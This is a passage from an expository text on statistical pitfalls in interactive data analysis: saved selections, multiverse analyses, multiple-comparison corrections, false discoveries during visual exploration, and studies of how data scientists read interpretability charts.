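A saved selection can run without errors on new data and still pick the wrong points. Gadhave, Cutler and Lex (2022), in *Reusing Interactive Analysis Workflows*, compare ways of saving a selection. The simplest is to list the selected points, and another is to save a range, such as "value above 10".

Suppose an analyst removes rows B and D from a four-row table because their values look too high. Later, someone corrects a typo in B and adds a fifth row.

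| Row | Old value | New value | Saved list: "B and D" | Saved rule: "above 10" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | keeps | keeps |
| B | 12 | 7 | removes | keeps |
| C | 5 | 5 | keeps | keeps |
| D | 15 | 15 | removes | removes |
| E | (none) | 20 | keeps | removes |

On the old data, the list and the rule both give an average of 4 for the remaining rows. On the new data, the list removes a value that is now ordinary and keeps the most extreme one, which gives an average of 9.3. The rule gives 5. The rule works better because it includes at least part of the analyst's reason for the selection, while the list includes only the result on one day.

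A box drawn on a chart is also a rule, but often a stricter one than the analyst intended. A box on the avalanche chart limits both elevation and thickness, so it would miss a new report from an impossible 16,000 feet if the avalanche was thicker than the box's upper limit.

Rules fail when the data as a whole shift. If a new instrument adds 10 to every reading, "above 10" removes every row in the example. For such cases, the researchers propose saving a pattern, such as "all outliers" or "this cluster". The software ranks patterns that might explain the analyst's selection, and the analyst picks one. On new data, the software reruns the same detection method and finds the outliers wherever they now are. This is the most flexible option, but it gives the analyst less control over what is deleted, and some outliers are genuine readings.

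A list of points is still the right choice when the reason for selecting them applies only to those records, for instance when three participants have withdrawn from a study. Software cannot tell the analyst's reason from the selection alone. Gadhave and colleagues therefore built a review screen that shows how the data have changed and what each saved step would now do, so that a person can correct any step that no longer fits.

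They also suggest trimming the history before reuse by removing failed attempts and selections that didn't affect the outcome. The trimmed history is useful for someone who wants to repeat the analysis later, but a reader who wants to know how many things the analyst tried before finding a result needs the removed steps. It is probably best to save both versions.

### Sixty analyses instead of one

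Even a complete history covers only the analyses that one person tried. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) argued that researchers choose among several defensible ways to exclude, transform and code their data. They proposed running all the reasonable alternatives and reporting the full set of results, which they called a multiverse analysis.

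Their test case was a published study that found the link between women's fertility and religiosity depended on whether the women were single or in a relationship. The original result came from a single analysis with a p-value of .012 (Tuerlinckx, Vanpaemel and colleagues, 2019, *Increasing transparency through a multiverse analysis (and a few other things)*). A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and many researchers treat anything below .05 as a finding. But the original team could have classified the women's fertility or relationship status differently, and had done so in other papers. Steegen and colleagues used those papers as a guide and ran between 120 and 210 versions of each analysis.

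The numbers add up quickly. Suppose the author of a dashboard wants to know which of two language models, A or B, answers more questions correctly. The author has to decide:

- how to treat questions that a model declines to answer: count them as wrong, leave them out or ask again (3 options);
- whether to remove questions that are nearly identical (2 options);
- whether to average over all questions or first within each topic (2 options);
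- which of five wordings to use for the instructions (5 options).

That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 60 analyses, and an ordinary paper shows one of them. A fifth choice with four options would raise the total to 240. Writing a separate script for each is impractical, so *Boba* (Liu, Kale and colleagues, 2020) provides a small programming language for specifying a multiverse. Some recent multiverses include billions of analyses.

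In *Increasing the Transparency of Research Papers with Explorable Multiverse Analyses* (2019), Dragicevic, Jansen and colleagues put alternative analyses inside the paper, so that when a reader changes an option on the page, the results change too. Their companion website, *Explorable Multiverse Analyses*, has five working examples. One reproduces part of the religiosity analysis, with menus for choices such as which participants to exclude. Another re-examines a study of "power poses" and lets readers set a prior, a mathematical statement of what they believed before seeing the data.

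Dragicevic and Jansen's *Re-Evaluating the Efficiency of Physical Visualizations* examines whether people find information faster in a solid three-dimensional bar chart than in one on a screen. Readers can switch, for instance, between raw completion times and their logarithms, which reduce the influence of a few very slow participants. Dragicevic and Jansen conclude that the findings hold up across the statistical choices, and readers can check this as they read, unlike in an ordinary paper.

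### Authors choose the options, and readers choose the result

An explorable paper can still mislead, because its authors decide which options to include. In the example with two language models, suppose A wins with the first four wordings of the instructions and B wins with the fifth, whatever the other settings. A then wins 48 of the 60 analyses and B wins 12. An author who prefers A could leave out the fifth wording. A would then win all 48 remaining analyses, and readers would probably find the page more convincing than a paper with a single analysis.

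Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman warn in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that, in the worst case, researchers may decide which analyses count as equivalent based on whether they support the desired result. Researchers might also leave a multiverse out of the paper if it does not support the main conclusion.

Honest researchers also disagree about which analysis options to use. Rohrer and colleagues describe a dispute over digital technology and the well-being of adolescents. In 2019 Orben and Przybylski ran a multiverse analysis on three large datasets and concluded that any association was small. Twenge and colleagues questioned some of their choices, ran their own multiverse analysis on the same data and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. Both teams reported many analyses, so a reader who trusted a result because of the number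 of analyses behind it would have reached a different conclusion depending on which paper they read.

Readers can pick the version they like. Someone who prefers model B can select the fifth wording, copy the chart and pass it on without mentioning the 48 analyses in which B lost. Rohrer and colleagues note that readers of a multiverse study of birth order and personality can see exactly which analyses to pick to get virtually any result. This served as a warning about cherry-picking because the paper showed all the analyses, and for almost all the traits, the vast majority showed no significant link with birth order. A page that displays one analysis at a time gives less protection against cherry-picking.

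In the power-pose example, readers are supposed to set a prior using their own beliefs, so two readers can properly reach different conclusions. By contrast, the choice between raw times and logarithms should depend on the data, not on the reader's wishes.

### Showing every result at once

The usual way to counter cherry-picking by readers is to show all the results together. In a specification curve, the author plots all 60 results from lowest to highest, with marks underneath showing which options produced each one. B's 12 wins would sit together at one end, all marked with the fifth wording. Anyone who cites one of them has to ignore the other 48 results on the same chart, and the marks show that the disagreement depends only on the choice of wording.

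But a full display can also lead readers to mistake the share of analyses a model wins for the probability that it is better. Rohrer and colleagues, following an earlier survey of such charts, call this the "illusion of probability". A's 48 wins out of 60 don't mean there is an 80% chance that A is the better model, because the share depends on how many options the author listed. If the author adds two more wordings that closely resemble the fifth, and B wins with those as well, B's share rises from 20% to 43% (36 of 84 analyses), although neither model has changed.

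The survey recommended treating any result that appears in a defensible analysis as possible, however rare it is. This avoids the false percentage, but Rohrer and colleagues admit that it is unattractive to people who want a clear answer, because a single odd analysis can keep the question open.

The analyses may measure different things. Averaging over all questions measures how often a model is right on a typical question, while averaging within topics first gives a small topic as much weight as a large one. One model could be better than another on one measure and worse on the other, even with no uncertainty about either result. Rohrer and colleagues cite a reanalysis of a large political science multiverse in which much of the variation came from statistical models that were no longer justified once the target was clearly defined. An author can avoid mixing targets by first deciding what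 to measure and then running a separate multiverse for each target, although that gives readers more to work through.

Other proposals try to limit authors' control over the options. Heyman, Pronizius and colleagues describe how to collect the choices from many researchers, so that no single team decides what is reasonable, in *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis Decisions*. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, offer guidance on judging whether options are defensible and equivalent, and on preregistration (recording the plan in advance). Preregistration protects more directly against an author dropping the fifth wording after seeing the results. A crowd could suggest options the author never thought of, but its members may not agree on which ones to include.

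How well readers cope with these reports is less clear. Rohrer and colleagues suspect that misinterpretation "may be the rule rather than the exception" when readers see hundreds of results at once. They base this on general research into how people handle statistics, not on observations of people reading a multiverse, so their prediction is plausible but still needs a direct test. They mention Milliways, a tool that lets readers narrow a multiverse to the analyses they consider justified. It makes the task easier only for readers willing to judge the analyses, and it could also help someone keep only those that give the answer they want.

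AI agents are making multiverses much easier to produce. In *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, a blog post about the paper, Jessica Hullman (2026) writes that a coding agent can already replicate a paper's analyses and turn them into an interactive page. Having the agent identify the decisions and vary them is then a small step. A reviewer could therefore test the fifth wording even if the author had left it out. The reviewer would have to check the agent's code, because many of the dashboards in Wang and Deng's tests ran smoothly but contained errors. Hullman worries mainly that people will run these checks on a large scale without first working out which variations belong together or what differences in their results mean.

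## False findings in free visual exploration

People exploring a dashboard create new analyses one filter at a time and rarely keep count, whereas readers of a multiverse report can at least count the analyses. This makes false discoveries hard to spot in dashboard exploration.

### Twenty slices of a benchmark

By the usual standard, a statistical test on pure noise gives a false positive 5% of the time. Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Odds and Insights* that an analyst who runs ten such tests on pure noise has about a 40% chance of at least one false positive, because the chance of getting none is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

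Suppose a dashboard compares two language models on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and has a menu of 20 topics, and the models are equally good at every topic. A viewer who tests the gap on each topic has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference (1 − 0.95²⁰), and will find one on average. False positives favour either model equally often, so a viewer hoping to show that model A is better has about a 40% chance of finding a topic that seems to prove it. These false differences can be large, because if each topic has 100 questions and both models have a true accuracy of 70%, a gap of 13 percentage points is enough to count as significant in an ordinary test.

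Combining filters increases the number of false findings. Three menus with five settings each give 125 views, and on average about six of them will show a false difference.

Comparing more models also raises the chance of a false finding. Four models make six pairs, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) puts the chance of at least one false positive at up to 26%, or about 19% in a simulation. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, gives an example with nine models, or 36 pairs, tested on 14,042 questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. After correction for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

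Some chance findings are easy to dismiss. Binnig, De Stefani and colleagues ran an online survey for *Towards Sustainable Insights* and found that people who go to saunas were more likely to know that Mike Stonebraker, a database researcher, is not a character in *The Simpsons*. A 14-point lead over another model on legal questions is harder to dismiss as chance, because one model could easily be better at law.

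### How the Benjamini-Hochberg correction works

The standard remedy is to demand stronger evidence when there are more tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%. When there are many tests, it is so strict that it misses many real differences.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is more lenient. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the share of reported findings that are false, averaged over many repetitions of the study. Suppose a viewer has tested five topics and wants a false discovery rate of at most 5%. The viewer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit, which is its rank divided by 5 and multiplied by 0.05:

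| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | no |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | no |

The viewer finds the last p-value that is within its limit, here the third, and keeps it and every one before it, which leaves three findings. Without a correction, the viewer would keep four, because 0.045 is below 0.05. With Bonferroni, the viewer would keep only one. The viewer can also keep a p-value that exceeds its own limit. If the second one were 0.022, for example, the viewer would still keep it because the third is within its limit.

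The calculation is valid only if it counts every comparison the viewer made. Suppose the viewer had also looked at 15 other topics, seen nothing interesting (all their p-values were above 0.20), and forgotten about them. With 20 tests, the limits start at 0.0025 and rise by 0.0025 at each rank. The smallest p-value, 0.003, is now above its limit, and so are all the others, so none of the three findings remains significant. This is why *evalci* corrects for every comparison performed, including those that nobody reports.

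### The garden of forking paths

Even a full count of the tests may be too low. A viewer might look at a bar chart of all 20 topics, notice that model A is ahead on law, and run a single test on the legal questions. If model B had been ahead on chemistry, the viewer would have tested chemistry instead. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem the "garden of forking paths" in 2013. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) summarise Gelman and Loken's argument that a p-value can be invalid even when the analyst runs only one test, because the analyst chose that test after seeing the data.

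Pu and Kay, in *The Garden of Forking Paths in Visualization*, apply the idea to visual tools. They define the problem as "unaddressed flexibility in data analysis that leads to unreliable conclusions". This includes multiple comparisons and adjusting a model's settings until the result looks right. They believe that most analysts who do this are honest, and that tool designers share the blame because their tools rarely separate exploring from confirming. One of their examples is a demonstration video for TimeSearcher, a tool for searching through data that change over time. In it, the tool's designers quickly try many possible associations and never mention that some could be due to chance.

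Filtering becomes risky when a viewer generalises beyond the data on the screen. In Pu and Kay's example, someone looking for a house can apply as many filters as they like because they only want to find a particular house. Similarly, a dashboard user can safely report that a model answered 61 of 100 legal questions correctly, but calling the model weak at law is a claim about questions outside those 100.

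Different analysts also make different choices. Balaji and colleagues cite a study in which 29 teams used the same data to ask whether football referees give more red cards to players of colour. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. Balaji and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment by Bertran and colleagues in which AI analysts worked separately on the same dataset and hypothesis. The AI analysts' conclusions varied about as much as those of human teams. Even among analyses with sound methods, the results changed with the language model and the persona it was assigned. So someone who asks an agent to explore a dashboard and report the most interesting pattern still needs to know what else the agent tried.

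### What people report when they explore freely

Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured how often people make false discoveries when they explore data visually. They generated the data, so they knew its real patterns, and found that over 60% of what people reported was false. Zgraggen's doctoral thesis, *Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (2018), gives a full account of the study.

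The 28 participants were students with some experience of data tools who had taken at least an introductory statistics course. Each received a different dataset of 300 or 1,000 records, describing either the customers of an online shop or people's sleep. The software had grouped the attributes at random into correlated pairs. For example, age might be correlated with the amount a customer spends but with no other attribute.

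The participants used a working interactive tool that let them drag attributes onto a canvas to make charts, filter one chart by selecting bars in another, and combine filters. After a 15-minute tutorial, they had up to 15 minutes to explore, and wrote down any "reliable observations" that might help the shop or the sleepers.

For about 70% of the observations, the researchers could tell whether they were true by looking at how the software had generated the data. For the rest, such as a claim about the average age in one region, they generated 100 million records in the same way and checked the claim against those. The 28 students made 155 observations that the researchers could score. The thesis gives averages per person, which correspond to these totals:

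| What the student reported | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a pattern | 28 | 91 | 119 |
| There is no pattern | 35 | 1 | 36 |

On average, 62.5% of a student's observations were wrong, which the published paper reports as "over 60%". The false discovery rate, which counts only claims that a pattern exists, was higher, at 73.8%, though later papers sometimes use that term for the first figure. Students who reported that two things were unrelated were nearly always right.

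The way the data were built partly explains these figures. The shop data had 12 attributes, and only 6 of the 66 possible pairs were really related. Someone who picked pairs at random and called them related would be wrong 91% of the time, though this comparison is rough because many observations were about averages or rankings. The students did better than that, and they would probably have made fewer false discoveries in data with more real patterns. They also had no particular reason to be cautious, since a wrong observation had no consequences for them. Zgraggen warns that the error rate could vary greatly with other users, tools and datasets. The study is good evidence that free exploration can produce mostly false findings, but 60% is not a typical figure for dashboards.

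Students who rated their statistical knowledge higher were not significantly more accurate, but a study of 28 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

### Turning remarks into tests

About a quarter of the students said they would want to check an observation with a statistical test. The researchers did this for them, using a matching test for each of five types of observation, which were claims about an average, a spread, the shape of a distribution, a correlation or a ranking. One student wrote that people over 55 seem to sleep less than younger people. To test a claim like this, the software shuffles the records between the two age groups many times and counts how often a difference at least as large appears by chance.

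The researchers tried three ways of checking, all with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction:

- When they tested the reported observations on the data the student had explored, the false discovery rate fell from 73.8% to 11%.
- When they tested them on newly generated data, it fell to about 5%.
- When they used the original data but also counted the comparisons that students had made and not reported, it again fell to about 5%.

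Most of the improvement came from simply running a test. A dashboard that showed an ordinary corrected test next to each chart would have removed most of the false discoveries in this study, even if it hadn't counted everything the student looked at.

Obtaining that count took a lot of work. The researchers recorded each student's screen, voice and eye movements, then watched the video with the student, pausing at every interaction to ask what the student had been comparing. They found 620 unreported comparisons, or four for every reported observation. A click history, such as the one Trrack saves, would show which charts a student had opened, but not that the student had glanced from one bar to another and seen nothing of interest.

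### Why focused questions give a lower error rate

*Characterizing Exploratory Visual Analysis* (Battle and Heer, 2019) reports a much more encouraging result. The study observed 27 users of Tableau, a popular commercial program for exploring data, as they answered questions about three datasets. Like Zgraggen's students, these participants used live software. On focused questions with a measurably correct answer, they were right more than 80% of the time.

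Their error rate of less than 20% cannot be compared directly with the false discovery rate of 73.8%, because the two have different denominators. An error rate is the share of all answers that are wrong, while a false discovery rate is the share of claimed patterns that are false. Suppose an analyst considers 100 possible patterns, of which 10 are real, and claims 20, of which 8 are real. The analyst has made 12 false claims and missed 2 real patterns, so the error rate is 14 out of 100, or 14%. The false discovery rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%.

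The fairer comparison is with the 62.5% of all observations that were wrong in the earlier study. The gap is still wide, but the tasks also differed. Sarma and colleagues report that one of Battle and Heer's questions was which of four aircraft parts appears to get damaged most often. A person can answer that from the data by reading the right chart correctly. Zgraggen's students had to decide what was worth reporting and whether it would hold beyond their sample.

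Battle and Heer suggest that their error rate was lower because their tasks were focused and their participants were more skilled with data. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has separated their effects by giving the same people focused and open-ended tasks on the same data. Writing down a question before opening a dashboard is still sensible, because noise in the data cannot have suggested a question chosen in advance.

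### Paying people to judge many graphs at once

Sarma and colleagues objected that the earlier studies gave people no reason to weigh a false finding against a missed one. Zgraggen's students may have thought they should report as much as possible. The displays also did not show uncertainty directly, which made it hard to judge whether a pattern was reliable.

In their own experiment, 180 people recruited online played a business analyst. They saw 12, 16 or 20 graphs at once, one for each sales region. Each graph used the profits of only 20 of the region's 200 shops. Participants had to decide for each region whether the average profit of all 200 shops was above zero. In about 70% of the regions it was not. The graphs were still images, and participants could only mark each one as profitable or not profitable. The study therefore tests how people judge many results at once, but not how they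 use filters.

Participants gained 50 points for correctly marking a region as profitable and lost 150 for incorrectly marking one. They gained 10 points for correctly rejecting a region and lost 40 for missing a profitable one. One false finding therefore cancelled out three true ones, which corresponds to a false discovery rate of 25%. Participants with good scores received a cash bonus of up to $4.50.

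A third of the participants saw a scatterplot of the 20 profits, a third saw the average with a 50% confidence interval (a bar showing a plausible range for the true average), and a third saw a density curve, which is taller where the true average is more likely to be. The researchers compared the participants with two automatic strategies. One tested every region without a correction, and the other used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

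| Display or strategy | False discovery rate | Participants with a positive score |
|---|---|---|
| Scatterplot | higher than the uncorrected test | 0% |
| Average with 50% interval | 39% | about 23% |
| Density curve | 34% | about 32% |
| Uncorrected test | 43–46% | |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 5–17% | |

People who saw scatterplots did worse than a statistical test with no correction for multiple comparisons. Of these 60 people, 39 counted the dots above and below zero, which can mislead when a few shops make very large profits or losses. People who saw intervals or density curves did better than the uncorrected test but worse than the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, and still exceeded the 25% target.

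Sarma and colleagues conclude that participants who saw these displays were probably making some imperfect correction for multiple comparisons. The participants may instead just have been cautious. A real correction becomes stricter as the number of graphs grows, but people made false positives at about the same rate with 12 graphs as with 20. Only two of the 180 participants described anything like adjusting in advance for the number of comparisons. Others became more careful after losing points, but dashboards rarely give that kind of feedback. Nine said they had guessed at random at least some of the time, some because they had given up after heavy losses.

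All participants were offered the same payments, so the experiment cannot show how much the payments helped. It does show that the display mattered, since people with the same data and incentives did much better when the uncertainty was drawn for them. However, people who made fewer false discoveries also missed more of the profitable regions. In a safety check, missing a real fault might be worse than investigating a false one, so the drop in false discoveries might not justify the extra misses.

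### Testing a pattern on new data or against noise

The most dependable safeguard is to test findings on data that nobody has looked at. An analyst can explore half of the benchmark questions and use the other half to test any patterns that look interesting. Testing on fewer questions is less precise. In the example with 100 questions per topic, testing on 50 raises the gap needed for significance from about 13 points to 18. Once the analyst has used the second half to choose among findings, it no longer provides an independent test. Savvides, Henelius and colleagues (2019) also point out in *Significance of Patterns in Data Visualisations* that some data, such as a single time series, cannot easily be split.

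Another approach is to show people what noise looks like. Savvides and colleagues describe an existing method in which a person tries to pick out the plot of the real data from among plots of simulated data. With 20 plots, someone who is guessing has a 5% chance of picking the real one. To check a chart of two models' scores, an analyst could make 19 copies, randomly swapping the two models' answers to each question, and ask a colleague who has not seen the original to find the odd one out. If the colleague can't, the pattern is not clearly stronger than chance.

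Savvides and colleagues replace the human judge with a numerical test that gets stricter with every new view. They set the overall limit at 10%, allow 5% for the first view, and halve the allowance for each later view, which leaves only about 0.01% for the tenth. An expert who knows what to look for can make good use of the early, less strict tests, but someone who browses widely soon has almost no chance of confirming anything.

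Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration*, proposed building control of false discoveries into the tool. A later design in Zgraggen's thesis has a "risk gauge" beside the charts that lists the hypotheses tested so far and shows how much of an error budget remains. The weak point is that the software has to guess what the viewer is testing. One person who filters a chart by age may be comparing averages, while another may be looking at the shape of the distribution. Even when given a transcript of what students said as they reported an observation, a simple classifier picked the right one of the five types only 68% of the time.

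Pu and Kay suggest adjusting the estimates instead of accepting or rejecting them. Small groups produce extreme results by chance, so the software pulls each group's result towards the overall average, more strongly when the group has less data. Suppose two models score the same overall, their true gaps on different topics typically vary by about 3 points, and the noise in the gap on a 100-question topic is about 6.5 points. The software multiplies each observed gap by 3² ÷ (3² + 6.5²), or about 0.18. A 14-point lead shrinks to about 2.5 points, so a viewer is much less likely to see it as important. This suits people who want a good estimate more than a yes-or-no answer, although the result depends on how much the true gaps are assumed to vary.

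A multiverse report is a further remedy when the doubt is about the choice of analysis.

### Recent tests on language models and shared charts

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) describes JANUS, a procedure for a problem that benchmark dashboards raise, which is deciding whether a model really makes more errors on some kinds of question. JANUS starts with a fixed list of properties, such as whether a question is long, and measures how much the error rate differs between questions with and without each property. Then it shuffles the labels to create "decoy" properties, which can be related to errors only by chance. If many decoys show differences as large as those of the real properties, the real differences are not convincing. JANUS reports a property only if it beats the decoys and shows a difference of at least 10 points, in the same direction, on held-out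 questions.

The researchers first tested JANUS on 160 questions they had built to be hard in a known way. Claude Haiku 4.5, the model under test, made errors on 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and on 7.5% of the rest, and JANUS confirmed this pattern. On samples from two public benchmarks, JANUS confirmed none of the 7 properties in one or the 41 in the other. SliceLine, which searches for groups with high error rates, found such groups in both.

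The model's errors on the public benchmarks may still follow a pattern that JANUS missed, because the samples had only 150 and 115 questions. In simulations of that size, JANUS confirmed a real 10-point difference less than 4% of the time, and a difference had to be about 36 points or more to have an 80% chance of confirmation. The decoys were also no improvement on the older Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which confirmed the same patterns at a 10% false discovery rate with the same held-out check, and gave fewer false reports when there was no real pattern. A dashboard builder could therefore use the standard correction, and would gain more from adding questions than from refining the test.

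False findings also spread when viewers share a single chart without its context. In *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations*, Nadib, Kogan and colleagues (2026) tested a simple defence: adding a few comparison lines to any chart that users make with a data explorer. On a dashboard with 20 topics, a chart of the one topic where model A leads would also show some of the others. The 500 participants viewed ready-made charts of COVID-19 figures or share prices and did not explore the data themselves. With comparison lines, they judged more accurately how the highlighted country or company ranked among the rest and felt better informed. Even randomly chosen lines helped.

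The comparison lines also made people trust the charts more, which seems reasonable because the charts contained more information. Lines for similar countries or companies increased trust the most, but lines chosen to represent the whole range of the data were better at helping people judge the ranking correctly. A designer who picks the version that users trust most could therefore end up with one that informs them less well.

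## How data scientists read interpretability plots

Most participants in the experiments on false discoveries were students or people recruited online. Data scientists, who build models for a living, might read charts more carefully. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested this with 11 data scientists in a live notebook and another 197 in a survey. They concluded that data scientists "over-trust and misuse" tools meant to explain models. The evidence is fairly good for misuse but more mixed for overtrust.

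### A notebook with six problems

The researchers asked six data scientists at a large technology company what goes wrong in their daily work, and built six common problems into a test. Each of the 11 participants received a notebook with US census records from 1994 and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six participants had a GAM and its charts, and the other five had a more complex model explained by SHAP. Both models were right on about 90% of test cases. Participants read a short printed tutorial, explored the data and charts on their own, and then answered ten questions, six of which each touched on one of the problems.

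| Problem | What participants faced | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age set to 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Redundant features | Education listed twice under different names | 3 |
| Duplicate categories | Three different labels for federal employees | 1 |
| Arbitrary groups | Weekly hours cut into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and 90+ | 3 |
| Old data | A question about using the 1994 model today | 10 |
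| Too few cases | A request to improve the model by looking at 20 errors | 8 |

Analysts often fill gaps in their data with an average, and the average age in these records was 38. To imitate a harmful case of this, the researchers changed the age to 38 for 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000. Suppose the data include 250 of these high earners, and that 24 people really are 38, of whom 8 are high earners. Changing the ages of 25 other high earners to 38 means that 33 of the 49 people now listed as 38 are high earners. The share of high earners at that age rises from 33% to 67%, while the shares at 37 and 39 hardly change. A model trained on these records learns to associate being exactly 38 with a high income, and its age chart shows a spike there.

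The records also listed education twice, once as a category and once as a number. A model can use either column, so the two may split education's importance. If education has a total importance of 0.20 and each column gets 0.10, both bars rank below a feature that scores 0.15. A reader could then conclude that education matters less to the model than it does.

On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as finding one. They did best on the two that a question raised directly, the age of the data and the 20 errors. They made only 11 of 44 possible detections of the other four, which were in the data itself. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

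Their comments show how someone could see the spike and miss the problem. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on age, saw that it agreed with SHAP, and concluded, "All's good!" The test could not have exposed the problem because it used the same altered records. Several participants trusted the tools partly because they are public and widely used. Two others, by contrast, made little use of the charts, one of them after failing to work out how SHAP calculates its scores.

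### A survey with the feature names rearranged

The survey had far more participants, but they could not explore the data, the model or the tool. They looked at still charts and at the output of commands that participants in the first study had run, so the survey tests how people read displays, not how they use controls.

Kaur and colleagues assigned the 197 people at random to four groups:

- correct GAM charts (49 people);
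- GAM charts with the feature names rearranged (51);
- correct SHAP charts (51);
- SHAP charts with the feature names rearranged (46).

The rearranged charts showed the features that affected the predictions least as the most important, and vice versa. A reader checking the charts against common sense should have doubted them.

The researchers had preregistered eight outcomes. The table shows where they found statistically significant differences.

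| Outcome | Rearranged names compared with correct names | GAM compared with SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at reading the charts | no difference | higher |
| Confidence in understanding the charts | no difference | higher |
| Mental effort | no difference | lower |
| Confidence that the explanations were reasonable | no difference | no difference |
| Confidence that the model was reasonable | lower | lower, but only with rearranged names |
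| Readiness of the model for deployment | no difference | no difference |
| Suspicions about the data or model | no difference | no difference |
| Suspicions about the tool | no difference | no difference |

The accuracy questions were about what a chart showed, such as which feature ranked third. Participants could answer correctly even when the chart was wrong, so rearranging the feature names did not affect their accuracy.

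The researchers ran 40 tests, five comparisons for each of eight outcomes, and did not correct for the number of tests. The drop in confidence in the model would remain significant even under the strict Bonferroni correction, because its p-value was far below 0.001 and the significance threshold for 40 tests is 0.00125.

Participants rated the model's readiness for deployment on a scale from 1 to 7. About two-thirds thought it was ready, 14.2% gave a neutral rating, and 18.3% gave a low one.

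Few participants could explain what the charts measured. For the chart of a single prediction, 5.6% accurately described the score on its axis, and for the other two types of chart only 1.9% did. About half misunderstood the axis entirely, often taking the score for the model's prediction. Many of the rest just repeated the axis title, which could mean they did not understand it or were in a hurry.

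The overall ranking of features is easy to misread because features that affect people in different ways can rank equally. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) explains that both tools rank features by the average size of their scores across all cases, ignoring sign, and calls such rankings "makeshift". Suppose age adds 0.2 to everyone's score, weekly hours add 0.2 for half the people and subtract 0.2 for the other half, and capital gains add 2.0 for one person in ten and nothing for the others. All three features get a bar of length 0.2.

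### How strong is the case for overtrust?

The best support for the researchers' conclusion comes from how participants reasoned about the charts and how willing they were to deploy the model. Participants in every group took the charts at face value. One who saw rearranged SHAP charts put together a story about a married college graduate with a full-time job, and found that it "makes actual sense". Few participants wrote down any suspicion about the data, the model or the tool. People who saw nonsensical charts were about as willing to deploy the model as people who saw correct ones, although a sample of this size could miss a small difference.

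But the participants did notice the rearranged names, because their confidence in the model fell. (Wortman Vaughan's slides about this and other work, *We Need a Human-Centered Approach to Interpretable Machine Learning*, say that confidence in the explanations fell. The paper, which Wortman Vaughan co-wrote, found a drop only in confidence in the model.) Participants who felt that they understood the charts also tended to read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49), so their confidence had some basis.

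Self-reported trust in the tool rose little in the first study, from an average of 3.70 before the participants answered the questions to 3.90 afterwards, and 11 people are too few to tell whether that change is real. Trust in the tool was also the wrong thing to measure for this purpose. The tools had worked properly, since the spike at 38 correctly showed what the model had learned. The fault was in the data, so a careful analyst could have trusted the tool completely while rejecting the model.

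The deployment ratings are also hard to interpret because the question was hypothetical and participants understood "deploy" differently. One participant, who liked the performance figures, would "deploy it and see if it works", which sounds more like a trial than a final decision. The survey supports the claim that people recommended the model despite their doubts, which is narrower than a claim of general overtrust.

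Experience seemed to help a little. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and gave lower deployment ratings. But the researchers had not planned these analyses, and the links between experience and doubt were weak (the correlation between experience and confidence in the model was −0.27).

### More sceptical data scientists at a bank

*Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools* (Baghele, 2021), a master's thesis done at the Dutch bank ING, repeated much of the first study but got quite different results. Ten data scientists looked at a model that predicted whether customers would repay a loan secured on their home. They worked with the notebook through a shared screen and answered aloud. To plant an error similar to the false ages, Baghele had replaced the average age of credit accounts for 10% of the good customers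 with 78 months, the mean for all customers.

Nine of the ten participants noticed the resulting spike, compared with four of eleven in the earlier study. Their average rating for deploying the model was only 2.85 out of 7. None cited a tool's popularity as a reason to believe it. Trust in the tools again hardly changed, falling from 4.33 to 4.18.

The bank's data scientists did no better on the less visible problems. Only one noticed the duplicate categories, one the arbitrary groups and two the redundant features. Baghele found that participants under-used the tools more often than they over-relied on them. The nine detections include people who noticed something odd but did not look into it. One called the spike "interesting" and still rated their confidence in the explanation 7 out of 7.

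With samples this small, the two studies could differ partly by chance. Speaking aloud to an interviewer may also have encouraged people to mention things they would otherwise have skipped. Some participants said the model wasn't accurate enough, so the low deployment rating doesn't necessarily reflect careful reading of the charts. Still, the thesis is a good reason not to treat the 2020 figures as typical of the profession.

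Four of the ten wanted to ask colleagues on the business side whether the model's behaviour made sense. This seems to be normal practice. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and found that people often work together to make sense of a model. One person builds the model, others look for faults in it, and others use its output. A colleague who knows the customers might ask why an account age of 78 months stands out. Experiments that test people alone leave out this safeguard, although the interviews do not show how often it catches mistakes.

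### Stopping at a good enough answer

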